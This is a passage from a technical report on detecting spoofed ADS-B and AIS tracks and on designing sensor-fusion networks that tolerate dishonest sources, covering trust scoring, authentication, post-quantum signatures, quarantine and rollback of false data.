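*A Localization Approach for Crowdsourced Air Traffic Communication Networks* (2016) uses a crowd of receivers to estimate an aircraft's position, and flags the aircraft if its claimed position differs from the estimate by too much for too long. It correctly accepted 1,341 legitimate flights. *LoVe is in the Air* (2023) compares messages with what each receiver should plausibly pick up. On two public datasets, it wrongly flagged at most 0.106 per cent of legitimate data and missed at most 0.334 per cent of false data. If those rates apply to single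 messages, a legitimate aircraft broadcasting twice a second could set off a false alarm about every eight minutes, so an operator would want several failed checks before acting.

Signal checks can also fail when a false message is submitted over the internet, because the message has no radio signal and a dishonest contributor can invent its arrival time. Baege and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the receiver pairs observing a flight include a malicious receiver, and that the attacker has only one transmitter. Their check also accepts a real aircraft that broadcasts its true position under a false identity, as the Chinese drone did. Ships are harder to check than aircraft because AIS signals usually travel only 20 to 30 nautical miles between vessels and fewer receivers pick up each one.

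### Looking for the object itself

The most expensive test is to observe the object with a sensor that doesn't depend on its broadcasts. A radar already covering the area can do this quickly. If it detects a real aircraft in 90 per cent of its sweeps, the chance of missing one three times in a row is one in 1,000. If it sweeps every ten seconds, half a minute without a detection would be strong evidence that the track is false.

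That calculation assumes misses are independent, which is often wrong. A hill that hides an aircraft in one sweep will probably hide it in the next, and a small drone may be too faint for the radar to detect on any sweep. Operators therefore need to know whether the radar should have detected the object before they treat missed detections as proof that the track is spoofed.

Satellites can image areas outside radar coverage, but an image may take hours or days to arrive. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (2020) describes methods for using occasional observations by combining AIS, radar and satellite radar data. With each new contact, the software revises its estimate of whether a ship has left its expected route, including during periods when the ship isn't broadcasting. A late image can therefore still correct a track and help investigators decide which earlier reports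 to distrust.

Independent observation is much better at showing that an object is absent than at identifying one that is present. Radar has trouble identifying Russia's decoy drones as decoys, and a satellite image may not reveal which of two similar tankers it shows.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when spoofed tracks are rare. Suppose a system follows 10,000 tracks, of which 5 are spoofed. A test that catches 99 per cent of spoofed tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones will probably catch all 5, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,995 genuine tracks. Only about 5 of the 105 alarms, or less than 5 per cent, will be for spoofed tracks.

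If the test were repeated every 100 seconds, false alarms would add up to about 3,600 in an hour. Baege and colleagues make the same point about their own data, where a 1 per cent false alarm rate would have meant more than 58,000 false alarms in eight months.

The false alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate, as the same 10,000 tracks show when other tests examine them:

| Test | Spoofed tracks found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
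|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 5.0 | 100 | 5% |
| Baege and colleagues, stationary transmitter | 4.1 | 7.8 | 34% |
| Baege and colleagues, diverted aircraft | 2.4 | 1.2 | 66% |
| Two independent tests, each 99% and 1% | 4.9 | 1.0 | 83% |

The third test misses more than half of the spoofed tracks, but an operator can trust its alarms much more. Raising a test's threshold has a similar effect. In the drift example, lowering the ten-scan test's false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent would also lower its chance of catching the drift from 64 per cent to about 30 per cent.

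Two tests work better than one, provided they aren't prone to the same errors. A plausibility check and an innovation test both use the reported position, so one navigation fault can trigger both. An innovation test and a radar observation share fewer sources of error. But if a track must fail both before anyone investigates, any spoof that passes either one will go unnoticed. A system can instead use the innovation test to decide where to point the radar, and reserve serious warnings for tracks that fail both.

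### Faults, jamming and silence

Many false alarms come from equipment that is broken or badly set up. Baege and colleagues found an aircraft that broadcast its true position only occasionally and was otherwise wrong, often by a large margin. Its equipment was probably faulty, because the errors looked like jamming but continued for long periods and over a wide area. They also found two aircraft over central Europe using the same identity code. Their messages seemed to mix during decoding, which produced tracks that neither aircraft had flown.

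Receiver faults can be just as misleading. If a volunteer enters the wrong location for a receiver, the arrival times look much like those from an aircraft that spoofing has led off course. The researchers tuned their software to ignore some common faults, but warn that an attack may produce the same pattern. The problem of automatically telling faults from attacks is still unsolved.

Relay stations sometimes resend an old AIS message with a new time, which makes the ship appear to jump backwards. Park and colleagues remove reports that repeat exactly the same position, speed and course if the reported speed indicates that the ship is moving. A moving ship should have a new position each time, so the repeat is probably a relay error. They keep repeated reports from slow or stationary ships, because a spoofed receiver can also freeze at one position.

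Jamming often leaves no false position to test. A ship that can't calculate its position may send irregular reports or none, so a program that looks only for impossible movements will miss the jamming. Park and colleagues therefore also searched for places where several ships stopped reporting at about the same time. In Korean waters, they found 98 such events and 48 in which positions were distorted in a way consistent with spoofing.

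A gap on its own has many possible causes. *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023) lists technical problems, radio interference, weak signals and crews deliberately switching off their transponders. For three days in January 2026, SeaSpoofFinder's map showed no ships in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres near St Petersburg. Winkel and colleagues thought interference or poor coverage by the receiving stations might be responsible.

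Warships and many small boats don't have to carry AIS, so a radar contact with no matching broadcast may be a naval patrol or a fishing boat. An operator who treated every silent contact as hostile would be wrong most of the time.

Comparing a suspect track with its neighbours often narrows the possible causes. If a ship reports wrong positions wherever it goes, its equipment is the likely cause. If every ship starts reporting wrong positions on entering the same stretch of water, interference is more likely. If one track looks strange and those around it look normal, the ship could have a fault or a dishonest crew, or someone could have invented the track, and an operator may have to send an aircraft to find out.

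## Fusion systems that tolerate dishonest sources

Even good tests miss some spoofed tracks and catch others only after they have influenced the common picture. Engineers therefore also design fusion systems to stay roughly accurate while some sources send false reports. These designs need more sensors than the job would otherwise require, and they work only while the number of dishonest sources stays below a limit.

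### Limiting the influence of one report

In the earlier example, an honest source puts an object at 0 metres and is accurate to 100 metres, while a dishonest one puts it at 250 metres and claims to be accurate to 20. If the system weights reports by their stated accuracy, adding a second honest source with the same reading and accuracy as the first only moves the fused position from 240 metres to about 231. If the system instead takes the median, or middle value, of the three reports, it gets the correct answer of 0.

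The median does not depend on the accuracy that each source claims, and a false report of 250 kilometres has no more effect on it than one of 250 metres. Honest reports contain random errors and rarely agree exactly, but with two honest sources and one dishonest one, the median always stays within the range of the honest reports. If the honest reports are −40 and 60 metres, an attacker can move the result to 60 metres but no further.

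This protection reduces accuracy somewhat when every source is honest. Three independent sources, each accurate to 100 metres, give an average accurate to 58 metres and a median accurate to 67. The loss is much greater if one source is far better than the others. With one radar accurate to 10 metres and two accurate to 100, the weighted average is accurate to about 10 metres and the median only to about 43. A system can avoid most of this loss by using the weighted average and switching to the median only when the two are far apart. An attacker could still introduce errors too small to trigger the switch.

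Another approach is to cap the innovation, which is the difference between a measurement and the prediction. Ghods and Doostmohammadian use a cap as well as the check that discards suspicious measurements. With a cap of 50 metres, a measurement 250 metres from the prediction moves the track no further than one 50 metres away would. In their simulations, a lower cap made tracking steadier but less responsive to real changes, so a ship that turned sharply might appear to continue straight ahead for longer.

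### How many dishonest sensors are too many

A more general limit comes from research on secure state estimation, which studies how to recover an object's position and motion when some measurements are false. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that a system is guaranteed to tolerate q dishonest sensors only if the object's state remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining measurements, collected over time, are enough to work out the state.

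If up to q sensors may be dishonest, the system must be able to determine an aircraft's position after any 2q sensors are removed, because it doesn't know which ones are dishonest. Suppose the readings could fit an aircraft at either of two positions, X and Y. Each position would mean that a different group of up to q sensors is reporting falsely, so the two groups together may include as many as 2q sensors. The system can rely only on the rest. If those are enough to determine the position, they can't fit both X and Y, so the system can reject one of them.

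The number of sensors a fusion system needs to tolerate dishonest ones depends on what each sensor measures. A radar that measures range and bearing can locate a stationary buoy by itself, so a system with three radars can tolerate one dishonest radar, and a system with five can tolerate two. An infrared sensor measures only bearing, so locating the buoy takes two of them at different sites. Tolerating one dishonest infrared sensor therefore takes at least four in total, positioned so that any two could locate the buoy.

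An honest majority of sensors isn't always enough to correct a false measurement. If five sensors track an aircraft but only one measures its height, the other four can't correct a false height. Shoukry and Tabuada show that if half or more of the sensors are dishonest, no method can guarantee the right answer from the measurements alone, whatever the sensors measure.

Their proof assumes that the object moves according to a known linear model, that honest sensors make no errors, and that the attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) likewise guarantees an exact answer only for systems without noise. With real sensors, an attacker can usually hide an error about as large as the sensors' normal errors.

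Networks without a central computer may face a stricter condition. The method in *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (2020) requires that the sensors left after removing any 2q can determine the state from readings taken at a single moment. To track a moving ship, some of those sensors would therefore have to measure its speed instead of working it out from successive positions.

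Checking the condition also takes a lot of computation in a large network, because it has to hold for every choice of 2q sensors. With 20 sensors and up to three dishonest ones, there are 38,760 choices. Engineers can check them all while planning a fixed network, but ships and aircraft keep moving in and out of range, so the number of dishonest sources a naval force can tolerate may change from minute to minute.

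### When several sensors share one weakness

The limit depends on how many sensors an attacker can control at once, and a single break-in may give control of several. Suppose a network takes the median position reported by five radars, three from one manufacturer and one each from two others. If the radars were independent, the network could tolerate two dishonest ones. But if an attacker finds a flaw in the first manufacturer's software, all three of its radars may send the same false position, which would make the median false.

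The network could survive this attack by combining each manufacturer's radars into a single report and taking the median of the three results, of which only one would be false. This gives up some accuracy in normal use, because three radars from the same manufacturer have no more influence than one. It also works only if the manufacturers are independent. If two of them buy the same signal processor, or the same contractor maintains their equipment, one compromise could again produce a false majority.

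Satellite navigation is another shared weakness. A ship's AIS broadcast, a drone's estimate of its own position and the position a mobile radar uses to place its targets may all depend on the same satellite signals. One spoofing transmitter could then affect all three, although they come from different suppliers and seem to be different kinds of evidence.

Adding sensors also gives attackers more equipment to target. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey of related methods, points out that a distributed system can often isolate a faulty part and keep working, but that spreading equipment over a wide, uncontrolled area exposes it to more threats. A sixth radar that runs the same software as the other five adds little protection against a flaw in that software.

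### Giving each source and track a trust score

A simple median does not account for a source's past accuracy. Trust-weighted fusion uses past behaviour to estimate how far to rely on each source. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* describes one such method, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE), which gives every source and every track a trust score from 0 to 1. It is meant to defend against attackers who already hold valid cryptographic keys.

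At each update, the software:

1. Moves old scores towards a starting value or makes them less certain, because a source that was honest an hour ago may since have been compromised.
2. Estimates each source's field of view, including areas hidden behind buildings or other objects.
3. Compares each source's reports with the fused tracks that it should be able to detect.
4. Raises a track's trust if a source reports it, and lowers it if a source should have detected it but didn't. More trusted sources have more influence.
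5. Updates each source's trust. Reporting a trusted track or failing to report a distrusted one raises it, while reporting a distrusted track or missing a trusted one lowers it.
6. Gives less weight to distrusted sources and flags distrusted tracks.

MATE stores each score as two running totals, one of good evidence and one of bad. The score is the good evidence divided by the sum of both. Suppose three radars, each with a trust of 0.8, cover the same area. One reports an aircraft and the other two detect nothing. If the track starts with 1 unit of good evidence and 1 of bad, each scan adds 0.8 good and 1.6 bad. After five scans the totals are 5 and 9, so the track's trust has fallen from 0.5 to 0.36. This calculation keeps the radars' scores fixed, but MATE would also update them.

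Designers may want sources to lose trust faster than they gain it, so MATE can give bad evidence extra weight. If bad evidence counted three times in the example, the totals after five scans would be 5 and 25, and the track's trust would be 0.17. This catches false tracks sooner, but it also lowers trust faster in the track of a real aircraft that the other two radars are too weak to detect. The field-of-view estimate must therefore account for what each sensor can detect as well as where it is pointing.

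A source that only occasionally sends false reports can keep a high score. If the first radar also reports nine real aircraft, each with a trust of 0.95, its evidence averages about 0.87 even with the false track at 0.17. Scoring each track separately lets the software flag the false aircraft without rejecting everything that radar reports.

MATE's developers tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, at city junctions with four sources each, some on vehicles and some at fixed positions. They measured error with a score that combines position errors with a penalty for missing or extra objects. When one source reported stationary false objects, MATE removed 94 per cent of the error the attack added. When two of the four reported false objects that moved at random, it removed an average of 76 per cent.

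The second result is consistent with the limit on dishonest sensors, because that limit allows for attackers who coordinate. Two sources that invent objects independently will rarely report the same one, so they give each other little support. The paper acknowledges that coordinated attackers would be harder to expose. It leaves for later work sources that lie about their field of view, for example by claiming they can't see the area where they should have detected a real aircraft.

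In a third test, one source hid two objects. The fused picture hardly changed because other sources still detected them, but MATE quickly identified the dishonest source. That could give operators time to isolate it before it attacked a track that no other source could check.

### Trust without a central computer

MATE sends everything to a central computer, which the paper assumes is trustworthy. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) adapts the method for surveillance drones that exchange tracks directly. Each drone keeps its own trust scores for its neighbours and uses them as weights when combining their tracks through covariance intersection, the cautious fusion method described earlier.

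Giving a source a low trust score may not offset its false claim of accuracy. The table shows the results of several methods on the 250-metre example with two honest sources. In the methods that use trust, each honest source has a score of 0.9 and the dishonest source has a score of 0.1.

| Method | Fused position |
|---|---|
| Weight by stated accuracy | 231 m |
| Covariance intersection weighted by trust | 145 m |
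| Weight by stated accuracy, with a minimum uncertainty of 100 m | 83 m |
| Reduce the dishonest source's correction by its trust, as MATE can | 23 m |
| Covariance intersection weighted by trust, with a minimum uncertainty of 100 m | 13 m |
| Median | 0 m |

In the second row, the dishonest source has one-ninth the trust of each honest one, but its claimed accuracy gives it 25 times the weight. A system using this method therefore also needs a minimum uncertainty, or a rule that excludes sources whose trust falls below a threshold. MATE's smaller error results from a single false report, and repeated false reports could move the track further.

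Hallyburton and Pajic tested their method in CARLA with up to 50 simulated drones. In one case study they used 25, some of which started reporting false objects after 1.5 seconds. The share of tracks that matched real objects fell at first with or without trust scores, but with the scores it recovered to near its earlier level. A real system could make a bad decision before the scores adjust.

Trust estimates improved as the number of drones rose from 10 to 50, because more of their fields of view overlapped. In one arrangement of ten, one drone's view overlapped with no other, so no other drone could check its data. Performance declined as the researchers compromised more drones, but it stayed better than without trust scores. If a fleet comes from one manufacturer, an attacker could compromise many of its drones through the same flaw, and the researchers include that kind of attack in their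 threat model.

Drones that watch the same area can't search elsewhere, so overlap reduces the total area they cover. Designers can reduce the number of overlapping drones needed by giving well-protected sources a high starting trust, so that they outweigh unknown ones. But if that trust is misplaced, the system may accept a compromised source for longer, especially where few others overlap with it.

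Exchanging tracks also takes bandwidth. Hallyburton and Pajic put the data rate at just under 35 kilobits per second for each drone, compared with nearly 500 megabits per second for uncompressed high-definition video. Their figure covers only one track, though. In the same format, 100 tracks would take about 1.8 megabits per second at ten updates a second, or about 18 kilobits per second at one update every ten seconds. The slower rate may suit ships but would take much longer to expose a false missile track.

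Ghods and Doostmohammadian face a similar choice because their nodes exchange estimates repeatedly before each new measurement. In simulations without an attack, 100 exchanges gave faster agreement and smaller errors than 10 but required much more communication. Their method assumes that most nodes are honest. False measurements close to the detection threshold sometimes went undetected, so more communication wouldn't remove the need for other checks.

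### What a signature proves

Trust scores are based on what a source reports, whereas authentication checks who sent the report. With a digital signature, the sender uses a private key to calculate a code from the message, and receivers check the code with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed that exact message, so an attacker on the link between a radar and a fusion centre can't change a reported position without invalidating the signature.

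A valid signature doesn't show that the position is true, because malware inside the radar could create a false track before the radar signs it. An old report will also pass the check if someone resends it, so the signed message needs a timestamp or sequence number that lets the receiver reject repeats.

Many closed networks instead use a secret key that all members share, because this takes less computing and adds fewer bits to each message. A successful check then proves only that the sender has the shared key, so a compromised ship could send a track in another ship's name. Giving each member its own key would prevent this, but someone would have to issue the keys and withdraw any that an enemy captured.

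Attestation extends the check to the sender's software. A protected chip calculates a code from the installed program and signs it, and the receiver compares it with the code for an approved version. This can expose malware added after approval. But in the satellite simulation described earlier, the malicious program came from the supplier and passed integration as a normal component, so attestation could have confirmed it as approved software.

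### Signing satellite navigation, AIS and ADS-B

Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system began offering an authentication service to civilian users in July 2025. Each satellite broadcasts a code calculated from its navigation data with a secret key, then releases the key about 30 seconds later. A receiver stores the data and code and checks them when the key arrives. A forger can't calculate the right code without the key, and by the time the key is released, it is too late to send a forgery.

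The service confirms the contents of the navigation message, but not the signals' arrival times. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with different delays can still shift the calculated position, although this is harder than inventing a signal. Receivers also need software that supports the service, so a ship with an older receiver gains no protection, and its AIS transponder may still broadcast a spoofed position.

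AIS and ADS-B messages are hard to sign because they are so short. An ordinary AIS position report has 168 bits and an ADS-B message has 112, while a common type of compact digital signature takes 512. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are much longer. In a March conference presentation, Stern (2026) lists one of these, ML-DSA-87, as the general-purpose signature for U.S. national security systems. An ML-DSA-87 signature has about 37,000 bits, about the length of 330 ADS-B messages.

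Delayed keys like Galileo's need much less space, because each message can carry a short code. But a pilot or ship's officer would have to wait to learn whether a nearby report was authentic. Every country would have to issue keys that the others accepted, and ships and aircraft would have to protect them for decades. During the transition, receivers couldn't ignore unsigned reports, since many would come from real vessels that might be on a collision course, so an attacker could leave out the signature and pose as an older ship.

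Signing would still make it much harder to impersonate a particular warship or airliner. It would do little to stop an owner from falsifying the position of a properly registered ship, because the owner controls the equipment that holds the key.

### The push for post-quantum cryptography

Most public-key systems depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. NSA (2022) warned that a sufficiently capable quantum computer could break the public-key systems then in use. It also set new requirements for national security systems, which are networks that carry classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work.

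On 2 December 2026, the agency told the owners, operators and suppliers of those systems to move faster. It asked them to list where they use public-key cryptography, modernise how they manage keys, and decide what to do about equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new acquisitions must use quantum-resistant algorithms. U.S. officials said recent advances presented no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

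DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they may be able to read later. Sensor networks face a different risk. A signature forged years from now can't affect a decision about today's tracks, but a radar bought today may still be in service when forgery becomes possible, and the agency warns that some equipment may be impossible to secure by then. An attacker who could forge the signature on a software update might gain control of the radar.

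The replacements may have weaknesses too. Otto reports that research from the AI company Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related standard for exchanging keys, although the company said the method didn't break either in practice. Stern lists LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware. These algorithms depend on hash functions instead of the same mathematics, so a weakness in ML-DSA wouldn't necessarily affect a radar's updates.

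Equipment that can change algorithms is safer than equipment built around one. However, an attacker may try to make two systems fall back to an older, weaker algorithm. Designers therefore need to let operators disable old algorithms completely once every unit has been updated.

### Keeping track of where a report came from

Provenance records let a fusion centre recognise five copies of one report as a single observation. They should identify the original sensor and measurement time, then list the systems that changed or combined the data. If each system signs its own entry, a later system can't alter earlier entries without detection. But a compromised system can still falsely record what it received, so investigators may need to compare its record with the previous sender's.

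A full signed history can be much larger than the track. Five ML-DSA-87 signatures alone take about 23 kilobytes. A network could send a short reference with each track and keep the history on a server, but a ship that lost its connection could not look it up. Allies may also refuse to reveal which secret sensor produced a track. They could share a label that identifies reports from the same source without naming it. This would prevent double counting but make the source's quality harder to judge.

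Operators need only a short version of this record, such as "five reports, one original source", with the full list available if they want it. The display should also mark sensors that depend on the same navigation signal or software.

### Requiring corroboration

A commander can examine a track more closely based on one source but require independent evidence before firing. Two sources should count as independent only if one plausible attack couldn't falsify both. The matching radar and AIS data in the ship-malware tests would not meet this standard, but a radar track and a pilot's sighting probably would.

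Requiring sensors to agree can cause a crew to miss real threats. If two sensors each have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a missile, and their misses are independent, both will detect it only 81 per cent of the time. With a third such sensor and a rule that any two must agree, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. The crew can then require agreement without missing more missiles than it would with one sensor, but only where three sensors cover the same area.

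Corroboration also takes time. A radar 20 metres above the sea may first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in just over 90 seconds. If a second radar sweeps every ten seconds and needs three detections, confirmation could take a third of that time. A crew may therefore need permission to defend itself against a track from a single source, because a system that discounts such tracks would also discount real surprise attacks.

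A ship can take precautions, such as turning and preparing its defences, without waiting for a second source, but an attack on a distant ship or base that poses no immediate danger can wait for one.

### Quarantining a source

When a source becomes suspect, the system can stop using its reports in the common picture but keep receiving and recording them. Investigators can then compare the reports with those from other sensors and check whether the problem has ended. Disconnecting the source would cut off that evidence, but it may be necessary if the source is also sending malicious records that attack other software.

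Quarantining a source leaves any area that only it covered unmonitored. An attacker could try to trigger a quarantine by using two compromised sensors to make an accurate third one look dishonest. A person should therefore approve the quarantine of an important sensor when time allows, and the display should show the area that the remaining sensors can't cover.

*Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (Adhikari, Chaulagain and Subbarao, 2026) simulates a more automatic response. Four mobile sensors search for a moving target that can compromise two of them if they come too close. The other two are immune. The false data adds about 15 metres to a compromised sensor's distance measurements, enough to make the other sensors chase a target that isn't there.

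The software uses security alerts and the ways an attack could spread between sensors to estimate which sensors are compromised. It then excludes all their measurements. To restart the search, it finds the last time a compromised sensor's measurements agreed closely with the estimated position. It draws a circle around that position, large enough to include everywhere the target could have gone since, and sends the immune sensors to search it.

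The researchers ran the simulation 250 times, and the system found the target every time. In the 146 runs where an immune sensor found it first, the median time was 39 seconds. In the other 104, where a vulnerable sensor found it first and the system had to recover, the median was 52 seconds. Without detection and recovery, the sensors followed the false position with high confidence while the real target moved away.

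These conditions strongly favoured recovery. In the simulation, healthy sensors never caused false alarms, and two sensors were guaranteed to be immune. The target moved at no more than half a metre per second, a third of the sensors' top speed. Sixty seconds after the last trusted position, the circle would have grown by 30 metres, compared with 15 kilometres for an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second. The method also dates the start of an attack by looking for a clear disagreement, so a false position that drifted slowly could cause it to restart from a point that was already wrong.

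### Removing false data from fused tracks

Quarantine stops new false reports, but earlier ones may still affect the position, label and apparent accuracy of a track. In a simple case, the system can subtract them. If x is the fused estimate with covariance P, and x_b is the bad report with covariance P_b, the corrected estimate x_c and its covariance P_c are:

P_c⁻¹ = P⁻¹ − P_b⁻¹

P_c⁻¹x_c = P⁻¹x − P_b⁻¹x_b

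In the example with two honest sources at 0 metres, subtracting the dishonest report moves the position from 231 metres back to 0. The standard deviation rises from about 19 metres to 71, which is the accuracy of the two honest reports combined.

Subtraction is exact only if the reports were independent and the system has done nothing but add them together. When the object is moving, the tracker increases its uncertainty with each prediction, so an old report no longer has its original influence. The false report may also have caused the gate to reject honest measurements, which subtraction can't restore.

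Rollback is a more reliable method. The system returns to a copy of the picture saved before the first suspect report, then reprocesses the later measurements without that source. This can restore measurements from honest sources that the gate rejected and reverse a stolen label. The system must store every measurement, including rejected ones, but the volume is manageable. A system that receives a 100-byte report on each of 10,000 objects every ten seconds collects less than 9 gigabytes a day.

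Choosing where to start the recalculation is harder. Starting too late leaves false data in the picture, while starting too early takes longer and may exclude honest reports from the source. Operators also need a usable picture while the system recalculates. The system could run the new calculation on a separate computer, show where the result differs from the live display, and switch over after someone has checked the most important changes.

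A unit that received only finished tracks can't redo another unit's fusion. It has to ask the sender for a corrected track, and so does anyone who received a copy. Provenance records make it possible to find those copies, much as lineage records let engineers remove poisoned tracks from training data. A request to withdraw a track also needs a signature and independent checks, because an attacker could otherwise use it to remove a real missile from every display.

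Correcting the displays doesn't undo orders already given. The system should also keep a record of alerts and decisions that relied on the withdrawn track, so staff can contact the patrol, missile crew or headquarters involved. A radio call to a patrol already on its way may be more urgent than finishing the rollback.
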